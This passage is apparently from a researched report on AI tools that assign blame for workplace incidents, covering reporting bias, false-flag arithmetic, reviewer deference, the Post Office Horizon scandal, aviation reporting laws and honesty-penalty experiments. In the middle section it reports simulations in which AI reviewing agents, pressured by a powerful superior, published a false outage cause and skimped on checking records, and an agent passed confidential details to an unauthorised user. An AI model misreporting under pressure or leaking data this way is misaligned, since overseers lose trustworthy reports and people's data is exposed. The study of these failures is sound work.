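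Past reports may add further bias, because they reflect their writers' judgements about who was to blame. Medical Xpress' *Blame often attributed to others in patient safety incident reports* (2017) describes a UK study of 2,148 incident reports from primary care in England and Wales. The health workers who wrote them blamed a person in 975 cases, or 45 per cent. They blamed somebody else in 36 per cent of cases and themselves in 2 per cent. They blamed others more often in incidents that involved discharge planning, communication, referrals, or diagnosis and assessment, and often did so when they expected a complaint. Some of the people they blamed may have been at fault, but 45 per cent is far above the one in ten or fewer unsafe acts that Reason guessed were culpable, even allowing for the difference between acts and reports.

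A tool can pick up such habits from its examples. Tran and colleagues gave models the five most similar past incidents before asking about a new one, a common way to adapt a model to an organisation. This brought the models' stated causes slightly closer in meaning to the official ones, which is an improvement if the official ones are good. If nearly half of a clinic's old reports blame a colleague, the same method would probably steer the model towards blaming colleagues too, though Tran and colleagues used company reports and did not test this.

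The tests did not measure whether the tools lean towards blaming people, so the case for that lean rests on how the tools work and what they read. Some of the errors in the tests went the other way. In the file-upload example, the true cause was a change somebody had made, but the model wrongly gave a vague technical fault as the cause. A capable model that can read the retailer's code might also notice the missing unit.

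The answer also depends on what the organisation asks for. Ma and colleagues required their auditing model to identify where in the workflow a rule broke down and what would have to change. In one of their simulated offices, an AI assistant acting for an employee asked a specialist agent a harmless planning question and received confidential details that the employee was not allowed to see. The repair was to send the employee's permissions along with the request. After five such workflows were repaired, without anyone having to decide which agent was to blame, the original failures occurred in 3 of 100 new runs.

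Engineers who maintain AI agents also often look for the causes of an agent's failure in the wider system. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and found that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system, such as in how someone set up the task or what the model could retrieve. Organisations that investigate agent failures this way have good reason to investigate employees' errors the same way.

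### What an error rate means for the people flagged

A tool far better than those in the first two tests could still wrongly flag many people, because the result also depends on how common real fault is. Suppose a hypothetical organisation has 1,000 incidents in a year, each involving one employee, and the employee was at fault in 200 of them. If a tool flags 90 per cent of the employees at fault (180 people) and 15 per cent of the other 800 (120 people), then 120 of the 300 people flagged, or 40 per cent, did nothing that deserves blame.

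This tool gives the right result in 860 of the 1,000 cases, rightly flagging 180 people and rightly leaving 680 alone, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 86 per cent accurate. But staff will hear about the flags, four in ten of which are wrong, and rarely about the 680 people it rightly left alone.

The share of wrong flags follows from three quantities. If p is the share of incidents with real fault, s the share of those that the tool catches, and f the share of blameless people it wrongly flags, then

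share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp].

With the numbers above, this is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.18), or 0.40. The tool catches 90 per cent of real faults in every row of the following table, and only the other two quantities vary.

| Incidents with real fault, out of 1,000 | Blameless people wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15% | 525 | 75 (14%) |
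| 200 | 15% | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| 100 | 15% | 225 | 135 (60%) |
| 200 | 2.5% | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The third row uses the upper end of Reason's guess, one in ten, and the same tool is then wrong about most of the people it flags. The first row might describe an organisation that runs the tool only where it already has other grounds for suspicion. A tool that performs well in a supplier's trial on suspicious cases could therefore do much worse when a manager uses it on everybody. The last row shows that, for only one flag in ten to be wrong at the original level of fault, the tool could wrongly flag no more than 1 blameless person in 40, instead of about 1 in 7.

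The example also assumes that wrong flags fall on people at random, which is probably not the case. Tomas's night shifts raise his figures every month, and Hanna's many changes put her near every outage. Someone in such a job could be flagged repeatedly for the same innocent reason, and a manager could take the repeated flags as confirmation that the person was at fault.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

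Organisations usually respond to this problem by promising that a person will check the output, as Amazon did for appealed camera events. If a careful reviewer with good evidence examined all 300 flags in the example, the 120 wrong ones would do little lasting harm. This safeguard works only if reviewers overrule the tool when it is wrong. Some probably will not because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it.

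An experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece tested this directly, though on school marks rather than incidents. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, Sofoklis Goulas and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed teachers a piece of student work with a mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. Teachers were told at random that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. The paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026.

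Teachers corrected overly lenient marks about equally often whether or not they believed the marks came from an AI, but they were substantially less likely to correct overly harsh marks if they believed an AI had given them. This widened the gap between how teachers treated harsh and lenient errors, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, by 22 per cent. That figure is a relative change, not the share of teachers who deferred to the AI. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people read strictness in an AI as competence but do not give leniency the same benefit of the doubt.

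If managers behave as the teachers did, human review will work less well on wrongful flags, which are harsh errors that hurt employees, than on missed faults, which are lenient ones. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. An organisation that assigns review to its keenest AI users might therefore be choosing its least sceptical reviewers.

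It is uncertain whether managers behave like the teachers. The teachers could see all of the student's work, which gave them everything they needed to correct the mark. A manager who reviews the message about Hanna sees a log that matches the tool's conclusion, because the tool drew its conclusion from that log, and this should make correction harder. But a manager can speak to Hanna, whereas the teachers could not ask the student anything.

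A second set of invented numbers illustrates how much the difference might matter. Suppose reviewers confirm all 180 correct flags, and clear 60 per cent of the 120 wrongly flagged people when a colleague flagged them but only 45 per cent when an AI did. With a colleague's flags, 48 of the 228 confirmed findings, or 21 per cent, would be against blameless people. With the AI's flags, 66 of 246 would be, or 27 per cent. Review still helps a good deal, since it removes 54 of the 120 errors even in the worse case. But each of the remaining 66 people now faces a finding that a manager has confirmed, which will be harder to overturn than an alert.

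Reviewers can also fail because someone has made checking burdensome. Ma and colleagues studied this in another of their simulated offices, with AI agents rather than people as reviewers. A payments system goes down for 47 minutes because an internal release has cut the number of database connections from 200 to 20. Somebody reports that an outside supplier caused the outage. The reviewer can open up to two records before publishing the official cause. In the logs, the internal errors begin about two minutes before the supplier's.

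The reviewing agent published the false claim as the official cause in 2 of 120 runs (1.7 per cent) when it came from an intern, and in 24 of 120 runs (20 per cent) when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The agents also opened fewer records when the vice-president was involved. In this simulation, opening a restricted record used 20 minutes of a 30-minute deadline and was visible to management. Under a powerful superior, it also added to the reviewer's career risk.

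Four of the ten models never published the vice-president's false cause, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning published it in 8 of 12 runs. Another 48 runs tested the effect of the title separately from the effect of power over the reviewer. Errors rose by 25 percentage points with power over the reviewer and did not rise with the title alone, but with 12 runs in each condition, the difference could be chance.

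This experiment applies most directly to organisations that use one AI system to check another, which is a cheap way to get a second opinion. For human reviewers its result is only a hypothesis, though the fear of reprisals that Reason described works in a similar way. The false claim in the simulation also blamed a company, not an employee. If the same pressure acted on people, reviewers would hesitate most to correct the tool's finding when a senior manager had already accepted it. When Ma and colleagues required an independent check of the evidence before anyone could enter a cause in the official record, the false claim got through in none of 20 runs, all with the same model.

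### When the employee was working with an AI

Increasingly, the employee under review will have been working with an AI when the incident happened. Suppose a coding assistant had proposed the value 30 and Hanna had accepted it. In four experiments with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people tend to blame the human rather than the AI, even though many people distrust AI and it makes a convenient target.

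Participants read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. For some participants the team was two people, and for others it was a person and an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than customers could repay. The text gave no reason to hold one member more responsible than the other. Participants divided responsibility between the two with a slider from 0 to 100.

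In all four experiments, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI, by 7 to about 14 points. When they judged somebody else, they gave an employee about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 to 55 with a human one. When they imagined themselves in the team, they also took more responsibility with an AI partner (48 to 59 points) than with a human one (41 to 48), even though nothing in the story suggested that they had done anything wrong.

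Nyilasy and colleagues favour perceived autonomy as the explanation. Participants saw the human as freer to decide than the AI, and this accounted for a little under half of the difference in the one experiment that measured it. Neither a threat from the AI to participants' sense of worth nor their views on whether it had a mind explained the result. Participants also allotted responsibility in much the same way whether the harm was serious (falsified financial information) or minor (wrong file numbers), which is a little surprising given how readily judgements of fault grow harsher with the harm.

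It may be fair to expect more of the human, who can question or reject what the AI proposes, but that depends on the job. An employee who must follow the software's recommendation, or who has only seconds to check each one, has little of the freedom that participants assumed. She could then be held responsible for a mistake that neither she nor any colleague could realistically have caught. Nyilasy and colleagues warn of unfair blame and distorted learning, and recommend safe channels for reporting near misses that involve AI.

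The participants were reacting to short written scenarios from one industry, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis plan. The participants said how they would divide responsibility but did not discipline anyone. The AI in the scenarios was a teammate, not an investigator. The experiments are relevant to AI-assigned blame because one incident can now involve both kinds of AI. An assistant may propose a change, an employee may approve it, and an attribution tool may then find the employee's name on it. A reviewer who divided responsibility as the participants did would be inclined to agree with the tool.

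### Horizon, a trusted record before AI

The Post Office scandal in the United Kingdom shows how an error can pass from one review to the next when every reviewer relies on the same record. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon did not use AI or assign blame. It calculated how much money a branch should hold and showed a shortfall if the branch held less.

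The Post Office held the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran its branches, liable for the missing money and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases. Several people could have stopped each case, including auditors, investigators, lawyers and judges. But the auditors compared the cash with Horizon's own figures, and courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could hardly produce that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

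In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects that could produce false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

The Post Office assigned blame through the same steps as a modern tool. Its accounting system detected a discrepancy, the contract linked it to a person, and the Post Office supplied theft as the cause. Counting the cash accurately could not correct the mistake, because the system's figure was wrong. Independent evidence would have included shortfalls at other branches, but sub-postmasters who rang the helpline have described being told that nobody else had the problem. Many made up the difference from their own savings, which balanced the accounts and hid the fault from anyone who might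 have looked for a pattern.

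## Does fear of blame reduce incident reporting?

The sub-postmasters who covered false shortfalls with their savings had good reason to keep quiet because they risked prosecution. In ordinary workplaces it is harder to show that fear of blame silences people, since unreported incidents usually leave nothing to count. Researchers have studied the question mainly in hospitals and aviation, and mostly before attribution tools existed. The people they studied feared a ward manager, a regulator, a prosecutor or the press, so the findings apply only indirectly to software that names people.

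### Wards that recorded more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a group of Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, reports that across eight units, the rate of detected errors was instead higher where members gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings.

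Edmondson pointed out that the rate of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to reveal them. A higher rate under good managers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nurses are more careless. Suppose the staff of one ward make 60 errors in six months and reveal a fifth of them, while the staff of another make 40 and reveal three-quarters. The records will show 12 errors on the first ward and 30 on the second, so the safer ward will appear to have two and a half times as many errors. Edmondson thought that where mistakes have serious consequences, willingness to report might affect the detected rate more than the true number of errors does.

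Edmondson's evidence for this explanation came from a research assistant who observed the units and interviewed their staff without knowing the error counts or survey scores. In the punitive units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the open ones, managers often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes. The number of detected errors rose almost linearly with the openness of the unit. Because the assistant had not seen the error counts, they could not have influenced his impressions, which is the best reason to prefer Edmondson's explanation to the idea that the open units gave worse care.

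This finding is still a correlation across eight units. Nobody knew the true number of errors, so the open units may have made more errors as well as revealing more. A unit with sicker patients gives more drugs, which creates more chances for error, and its staff may also have to talk to one another more. By contrast, Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, used a unit's reported medication errors to measure the benefits of trusted managers, which makes sense only if fewer reports mean fewer errors.

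### Training the managers

A study can get closer to cause and effect by changing how managers behave and then measuring what their staff do. *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, January 2026) took this approach at the 800-bed Ain Shams Specialized Hospital in Cairo. All 70 head nurses, none of whom had been trained in just culture before, took eight sessions of 90 to 120 minutes over a month. They sorted cases into human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, practised giving feedback without blame, filled in mock incident reports and rehearsed conversations about accountability.

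Only the head nurses took the course, but the researchers also surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after it. Any effect of the course on the staff nurses must have come through the way their managers treated them. The staff nurses completed a silence scale, rating how often they kept quiet in nine statements from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Three statements concerned fear of the consequences, three poor channels of communication, and three the belief that speaking up was not a nurse's role. A separate questionnaire covered error reporting.

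| What the staff nurses rated | Possible range | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, all nine statements | 9–45 | 31.8 | 19.7 |
| Silence from fear | 3–15 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Silence from poor channels | 3–15 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Silence as part of the role | 3–15 | 10.6 | 6.7 |
| How often they reported errors | 1–3 | 1.45 | 2.30 |
| Barriers to reporting | 1–5 | 2.85 | 1.95 |

The average answer on the silence scale fell from between "sometimes" and "often" to a little above "rarely". Silence from fear fell the most, but the other two kinds fell almost as far. The course also taught head nurses how the reporting system worked, so it could have reduced silence by removing confusion as well as fear. The nurses may also have rated everything more favorably the second time.

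The improvement is too large to accept as it stands. For the whole silence scale, Badran and colleagues calculated a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of 2.89, and researchers often call anything above 0.8 large. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the average nurse after the course would be less silent than about 998 in 1,000 nurses had been before it, although she had not attended it herself. The abstract gives a d of 1.5 for all the staff outcomes, which does not match the tables. The table of head nurses' knowledge levels accounts for only 50 of the 70 head nurses, and the total score for error reporting after the course is one point higher than the sum of its parts.

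The study also has design weaknesses that correcting the arithmetic would not fix. It had no comparison group, and the hospital was already working to meet national accreditation requirements on patient safety, which could have produced some of the change. Nurses rated how often they reported errors, with researchers in the room to answer questions, and nobody counted the reports the hospital received. A nurse who still feared her manager might well have given the answer the hospital wanted. Badran and colleagues surveyed the nurses again after three months but published only one set of "after" scores, so it is unclear how long any improvement lasted. Because the change followed the training, the study makes it more plausible that managers' behaviour affects whether nurses stay silent about errors, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much.

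### What happened when pilots and controllers gained or lost protection

Unlike the hospital studies, aviation has counts of actual reports from before and after a change in the rules. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided crashing the same way six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of the Danish aviation authority, traces the first American reporting system to this crash.

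That scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is one of the two programmes from which James Reason drew his five practices. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976 on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA has no power over pilots' licences, and it removes names before it uses the reports. The FAA generally waives the fine or licence suspension for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, unless there was an accident or a crime. The scheme has collected well over a million reports, so people will report on a large scale under these conditions. How many would have reported without protection is unknown, because the scheme offered it from the start. Some people also report to protect themselves, such as a pilot who has strayed from his assigned altitude and knows that a controller saw it.

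Denmark provides the missing comparison because its reporters first lost protection and later gained more of it. In 1997, according to Christensen, freedom-of-information rules forced the Danish authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Operators protested, and the country's accident investigators stopped passing extra information to the authority. In 1998 there were half as many reports as in 1996. Christensen mentions no new form, duty or procedure in those years, so disclosure is the most likely cause. But this compares two annual totals in one small country, and reports can fall for other reasons.

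Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the threat was prosecution. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Three air traffic controllers were prosecuted in what the prosecutor regarded as something of a test case. The court accepted that the control tower's facilities for preventing such incidents had been "less than optimal". Incident reports from controllers fell by 50 per cent over the years of the proceedings, according to *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety. The entry gives no yearly counts, but if the fall was a response to the case, prosecuting three controllers made many of their colleagues less willing to report incidents.

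In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) sets out how the scheme works for air traffic controllers:

- A controller who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline over it. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- Failing to report is an offence, and so is revealing a reporter's identity.
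- Reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators may give a name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence.
- An employer may still retrain a controller or limit her duties, but only for safety and never as a penalty.
- If a pilot reports a situation that a controller created, the controller is protected as long as she reports it too.

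The last rule makes failing to report an event risky as well as unlawful, because the other party may report it, and only people who report it themselves have immunity.

Denmark presented its early results to the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003). Between August 2001 and July 2003, reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75 per cent compared with the old scheme. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, of which about 2,500 (69 per cent) concerned flights, so the old scheme would have produced roughly 1,400 flight reports a year. Reporting stayed high, averaging about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year up to March 2007, according to Christensen.

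Danish air traffic controllers reported about three times as many losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, after the law. *Drawing the Line*, a report by the Leiden University psychologist Hudson, quotes the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, as saying that there were about 15 such reports a year before the law and 40 to 50 two years after it. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, gives a 65-fold rise in reports, from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in the first year after it. That comparison is misleading because controllers had reported only losses of separation before the law. Apart from losses of separation, the 980 reports mostly covered kinds of event that nobody had reported before.

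Even a threefold increase in reports doesn't show how much fear had reduced reporting, because the law made reporting compulsory at the same time as it made it safe. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held extensive briefings, let staff report from any computer and set up a department of six investigators who replied to each reporter. Any of these changes could have increased reporting.

If Danish reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until 2001, a rise of 75 per cent would have brought them back to only about 88 per cent of that level. The new law might then have done little more than reverse the 1997 fall. Christensen did not publish the yearly figures needed to check this. The falls in Denmark and the Netherlands are therefore better evidence about fear than the later rise, since no new duty or reporting system seems to have accompanied them. They are the strongest field evidence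 that exposure and punishment reduce reporting, though neither had a comparison group.

Many of the extra reports described a risk of aircraft entering a runway without permission, which helped the Danish authority trace the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded cases among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. The rise probably reflects better reporting and the fall fewer incursions, but the counts alone can't prove either.

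### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Fear is only one obstacle to reporting. According to a diagram in Christensen's presentation, before reporting, a person must recognise that something worth reporting has occurred, know the system and find it easy to use, and see enough value in reporting to outweigh the fear of consequences. The engineer who typed the wrong value three weeks before Hanna could have stopped at any of these points. She might have feared looking careless, thought the slip was an ordinary typing mistake, or expected nobody to fix the page. If she kept quiet for either of the last two reasons, a promise not to blame her would not have led her to report it.

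In English hospitals, staff cite lack of time as a barrier to reporting at least as readily as blame. Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies of the National Health Service in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*. In focus groups with 52 staff at a mental health trust, lack of time was the biggest barrier, and staff resented re-entering details already held in other systems. In a survey of 581 clinicians at 11 trusts, the main obstacles were lack of time, lack of feedback and a belief that nobody would act on reports. Many clinicians also said that fear of repercussions contributed to poor reporting.

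Doubts about whether reporting helps often come from experience. A survey of 267 staff at five hospitals in the same review found that only 28 per cent of those who had filed a report had received feedback, and only 33 per cent thought the main problem had been solved. Sixty per cent of staff had noticed similar incidents happening again. People involved in hospital incident reviews have doubts too. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 110 of them, nearly all in Australia. Of the 99 who completed the survey, 95 per cent thought reviews were valuable, but only 58 per cent agreed that organisations consistently accepted the recommendations.

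Such doubts can affect what people report as well as how much. Hudson describes research at a petrochemical company in 1990 that compared the causes of reported near misses with those of actual accidents. The near-miss reports focused more on equipment and design and less on organisation and conflicting goals. The researcher interpreted this to mean that workers reported the things they thought somebody could fix and accepted the rest as part of life. A company can therefore receive many reports but few about staffing or work pressure.

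Blame nevertheless appears in nearly all of this research. Many of the mental health staff believed that incident reports were mainly meant to find out who was at fault. In another of the English studies, of 44 ambulance staff, participants remembered a pervasive fear of punishment but said it had since eased. The clearest contrast is in *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture*, a survey of 212 hospital nurses in Qatar (Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues, 2023). The nurses gave favourable answers 86 per cent of the time on the quality of the reporting process and 88 per cent on the hospital's willingness to learn, but only 53 per cent on whether it treated people fairly after an error. The paper also cites an earlier Qatari survey in which 76 per cent of nurses felt that their mistakes were held against them.

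None of these surveys can show how many more reports people would file if they were less afraid, because they record only the reasons people give, and some reasons are easier to admit than others. Lack of time is easier to admit than fear, though complaining about a blame culture can also be a convenient way to criticize management. The reasons also overlap. If ten engineers have each kept quiet about a near miss, and six mention fear and seven mention a tedious form, at least three must have mentioned both. Neither a shorter form nor a promise of fair treatment would be enough on its own to persuade those three.

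Interviews give a better idea of how strong the fear can be. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 laboratory workers, most of them in places where people reported only serious incidents. One described a colleague who was retrieving frozen HIV samples without safety goggles when the vials burst and drops went into the colleague's eyes. Fearing a scolding, the colleague hesitated to tell the supervisor and sought medical help only after much persuasion.

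Another interviewee described a laboratory where senior staff had taught newcomers to skip weighing tubes before putting them in a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed and needs a balanced load. When the centrifuge exploded, people blamed the last person to have used it, although nobody had been balancing the tubes. The laboratory then introduced a booking system that would have recorded who was using the machine, but only a few people logged in. A third worker said that students often kept quiet about broken equipment, so staff had to check security-camera footage to see who had used it. Vijayan recruited the interviewees through personal contacts and paraphrased their answers, so these accounts are anecdotal. They suggest that people who have seen the last user blamed may avoid logging their use of equipment as well as reporting problems.

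### A reporting system for people who don't feel safe

At one American cancer department, the staff who felt least psychologically safe reported most, which suggests that fear does not always reduce reporting. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems*, studied radiation oncology, where doctors prescribe radiation, dosimetrists and physicists plan and check the doses, and therapists deliver them. All staff could report hazards, near misses and errors through a website. A committee from the different professions met weekly to review the reports, and one of its members investigated each problem and proposed a solution.

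Eighty-nine of the 127 staff filled in a psychological safety questionnaire scored from 1 to 7. Senior doctors had the highest average score, 5.68, and filed the fewest reports per person. Therapists had the lowest average score, 3.56, and filed 1.35 reports per person during 2018. Physicists and dosimetrists, who also had low scores, filed 1.78 per person that year.

Interviews with 24 staff suggested two explanations. The website gave people a formal way to be heard. A nurse said that staff used it when they felt their frustrations weren't getting through, and another thought managers would do nothing without a written document. It also spared them a difficult conversation. A physicist called it "an invisible barrier", and a therapist said that "even if you put your name on it, it feels safer". Senior doctors filed few reports, less because they kept quiet about problems than because they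 could talk to the person concerned or to a manager. One said she could ask the chief therapist to prevent a problem and expect it to be done.

This does not overturn Edmondson's finding, because the two studies measured different things. Edmondson's units differed in whether people revealed their errors, while Jung and colleagues compared professions by their use of one reporting system. Many of the reports in the cancer department may also have concerned other people's work or faulty procedures, and reporting those carries a different risk from admitting a mistake. Someone can be afraid to contradict a doctor in person but willing to file a report that a committee will treat as a problem to solve. The same person might stop filing if a report led to a finding against her.

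The pattern may also have a simpler explanation. Physicists and therapists handle the treatment plans and machines, so they may see more errors than doctors do. Jung and colleagues raised this question at the outset but could not answer it, because they counted reports per person, not per error seen. The reports also date from the year before the questionnaire, and all the data come from a single department. Of that year's 203 reports, 74 were anonymous, so the researchers could not link them to a profession and left them out. Staff with the most to fear had the most reason to file anonymously, so the comparison omits the reports that would be most useful for studying fear.

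## How does a tool that can identify the person change the decision to report?

Someone who keeps quiet about a mistake usually expects that nobody will find out. An attribution tool makes discovery more likely for the mistakes it can detect, and it may also make people warier of admitting the ones it can't. In a laboratory, unlike in most workplaces, researchers can see who made a mistake and who admits it. *The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026) reports two such experiments and a separate study of how people judge an imagined employee. The research measured what people lose by admitting a mistake to a manager and what their team loses when they don't, but it didn't use software to trace mistakes.

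### A manager, two workers and a mistake

Sloof and colleagues began with a mathematical model in which two workers report to a manager. Each worker makes a mistake with the same fixed probability, privately learns whether it happened, and then either admits it or claims to have made none. The manager chooses between two projects. The ambitious one pays the most but always fails if either worker made a mistake, and sometimes fails by chance even if neither did. The backup always pays a modest sum. Once the result is known, the manager can deduct money from either worker's pay.

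An admission is valuable because it lets the manager switch to the backup in time. The model sets each worker's punishment as follows:

punishment = (blame weight × share of blame × loss) − (honesty weight × share of credit × gain).

The loss is how much less the ambitious project pays when it fails than when it succeeds. The gain is what the team saves by switching to the backup. The weights describe how strongly the manager reacts to each. A worker's share of the blame is the manager's estimate of the probability that only this worker made a mistake, plus half the estimated probability that both did. Suppose Ana admits a mistake and Ben stays silent, and the manager thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ben is hiding one too. Ana's share of the blame is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, and Ben's is 0.15. Ana's admission also makes Ben look better to the manager.

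Sloof and colleagues drew from this the paradoxical prediction that workers will hide mistakes most when the lost earnings are largest, because the manager will then be angriest. In the model, a team can also get stuck in a situation where nobody admits mistakes. A manager who expects workers to hide their mistakes learns nothing from hearing of none, and so always chooses the backup. Admitting a mistake then changes only the worker's punishment, so nobody does it.

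### What people said they would do

For the study of judgements, 243 Americans recruited online imagined supervising a small drinks factory. A mechanic can put the wrong oil in the bottling machine because two bottles of oil look very similar. If the mechanic reports the slip, a technician limits the damage and the factory makes $400 that day. If the mechanic hides it, the machine breaks down and the factory makes nothing. The machine also breaks down through ordinary wear on about two days in ten, so the supervisor can't tell whether a breakdown came from a hidden mistake or ordinary wear. Some participants read that a good day brought in $600, and others that it brought in $10,000.

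On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the blame of a mechanic who admitted the slip at 4.6 on average when a good day was worth $600, and at 5.2 when it was worth $10,000. The normal bonus was $1,000, and they recommended $874 in the first case and $674 in the second. The slip was the same in both cases, so this is another instance of people judging an error more harshly when it costs more. The two similar bottles had obviously contributed to the slip, but every question was about the mechanic.

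Participants in this study still rewarded honesty. After an unexplained breakdown, they recommended a bonus of $408 in the $600 version and $377 in the $10,000 version, which was $466 and $297 less, respectively, than they gave a mechanic who had owned up. The advantage of owning up shrank as the stakes rose, which is the direction the model predicts.

### What people did with real money

In the experiments, participants kept the role of manager or worker for 20 rounds. In each round, workers had just over a minute to finish 20 short tasks, which involved adding or multiplying small numbers and identifying the colours of words that spelled the names of other colours. A single error or running out of time counted as a mistake, and workers made a mistake in about half of the rounds. Even when both workers did everything right, the ambitious project failed one time in five. The second experiment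 allowed much larger punishments and widened the gap between low and high stakes.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 264 | 144 |
| Ambitious project pays each member | €10 or €20 | €8 or €40 |
| Ambitious project pays if it fails | €2 | €0 |
| Backup pays each member | €4 | €2 |
| Most a manager could deduct from the two workers | €2 | €12 |
| Mistakes that workers hid | 34% | 43% |
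| Hidden with low stakes / high stakes | 33% / 35% | 42% / 44% |
| Average deduction for the only worker to admit a mistake | €0.54 | €1.99 |
| Average deduction for a worker who hid one while the other admitted | €0.09 | €0.50 |
| Average honesty penalty | €0.18 | €0.17 |

Hiding mistakes lowered earnings in Experiment 1. When at least one worker had made a mistake and neither admitted it, each team member earned €2.17 on average, before any deductions, compared with €3.88 when somebody admitted one. Managers used the information sensibly, choosing the backup about 95 per cent of the time after an admission and the ambitious project about 95 per cent of the time after none.

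Contrary to the prediction about stakes, doubling the prize in Experiment 1 and multiplying it by five in Experiment 2 made no significant difference to how often workers hid mistakes or how much managers punished them for admitting one. Sloof and colleagues suggest that managers may have seen that a costlier accident doesn't make the worker more culpable, which is how Marx thought they should reason. The experiments did not test this explanation. Keeping the same team together for ten rounds made no significant difference to hiding either. Workers in stable teams hid 36 per cent of their mistakes, against 32 per cent in teams that changed every round. In both experiments hiding became more common with practice, rising from roughly 30 per cent in the first round of a block to 45 per cent in the tenth.

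The honesty penalty is the extra punishment a person receives for disclosing a mistake compared with hiding it. In Experiment 1 it was small but statistically significant. In Experiment 2 it was about the same size but could easily have been due to chance. Managers in both experiments punished the team as a whole less after an admission than after an unexplained failure. But when only one worker in Experiment 1 admitted a mistake, that worker received about 85 per cent of the team's punishment, while a silent teammate who had also made a mistake received almost none.

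Sloof and colleagues describe the result as free-riding, in which a worker leaves the admission to a teammate, shares in the better project and avoids most of the punishment. The deductions reward this, but free-riding probably does not explain most of the hiding. To gain from free-riding in Experiment 1, a worker would have had to be at least 93 per cent sure that the teammate had made a mistake and would admit it. The true chance was about one in three. In Experiment 2, workers who expected others to admit mistakes were more likely to admit their own, which is the opposite of what free-riding would predict.

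Money alone can't explain why workers hid their mistakes. In about two-thirds of cases the teammate would not have spoken up, so admitting the mistake was worth €2 to the worker. That made an admission worth about €1.30 on average, against a penalty of €0.18. If the workers who hid their mistakes understood this, they gave up more than a euro to avoid something else, most likely looking incompetent to a manager and a teammate who did not know who they were. A worker whose manager knows her and decides on her promotion has more at stake.

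Keeping quiet also protected workers, because the software never revealed a hidden mistake, and after a failed project with no admissions the manager couldn't tell a hidden mistake from bad luck. In Experiment 2, managers estimated that such a worker was hiding a mistake 41 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 50 per cent. Half the time, they deducted nothing from anyone. A working attribution tool would remove this protection by showing the manager whether someone had made a mistake, and who.

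### A simple rule for the decision

A short formula can show what tracing adds. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the experiments. Suppose a person discloses a mistake when

c − b ≤ d × h.

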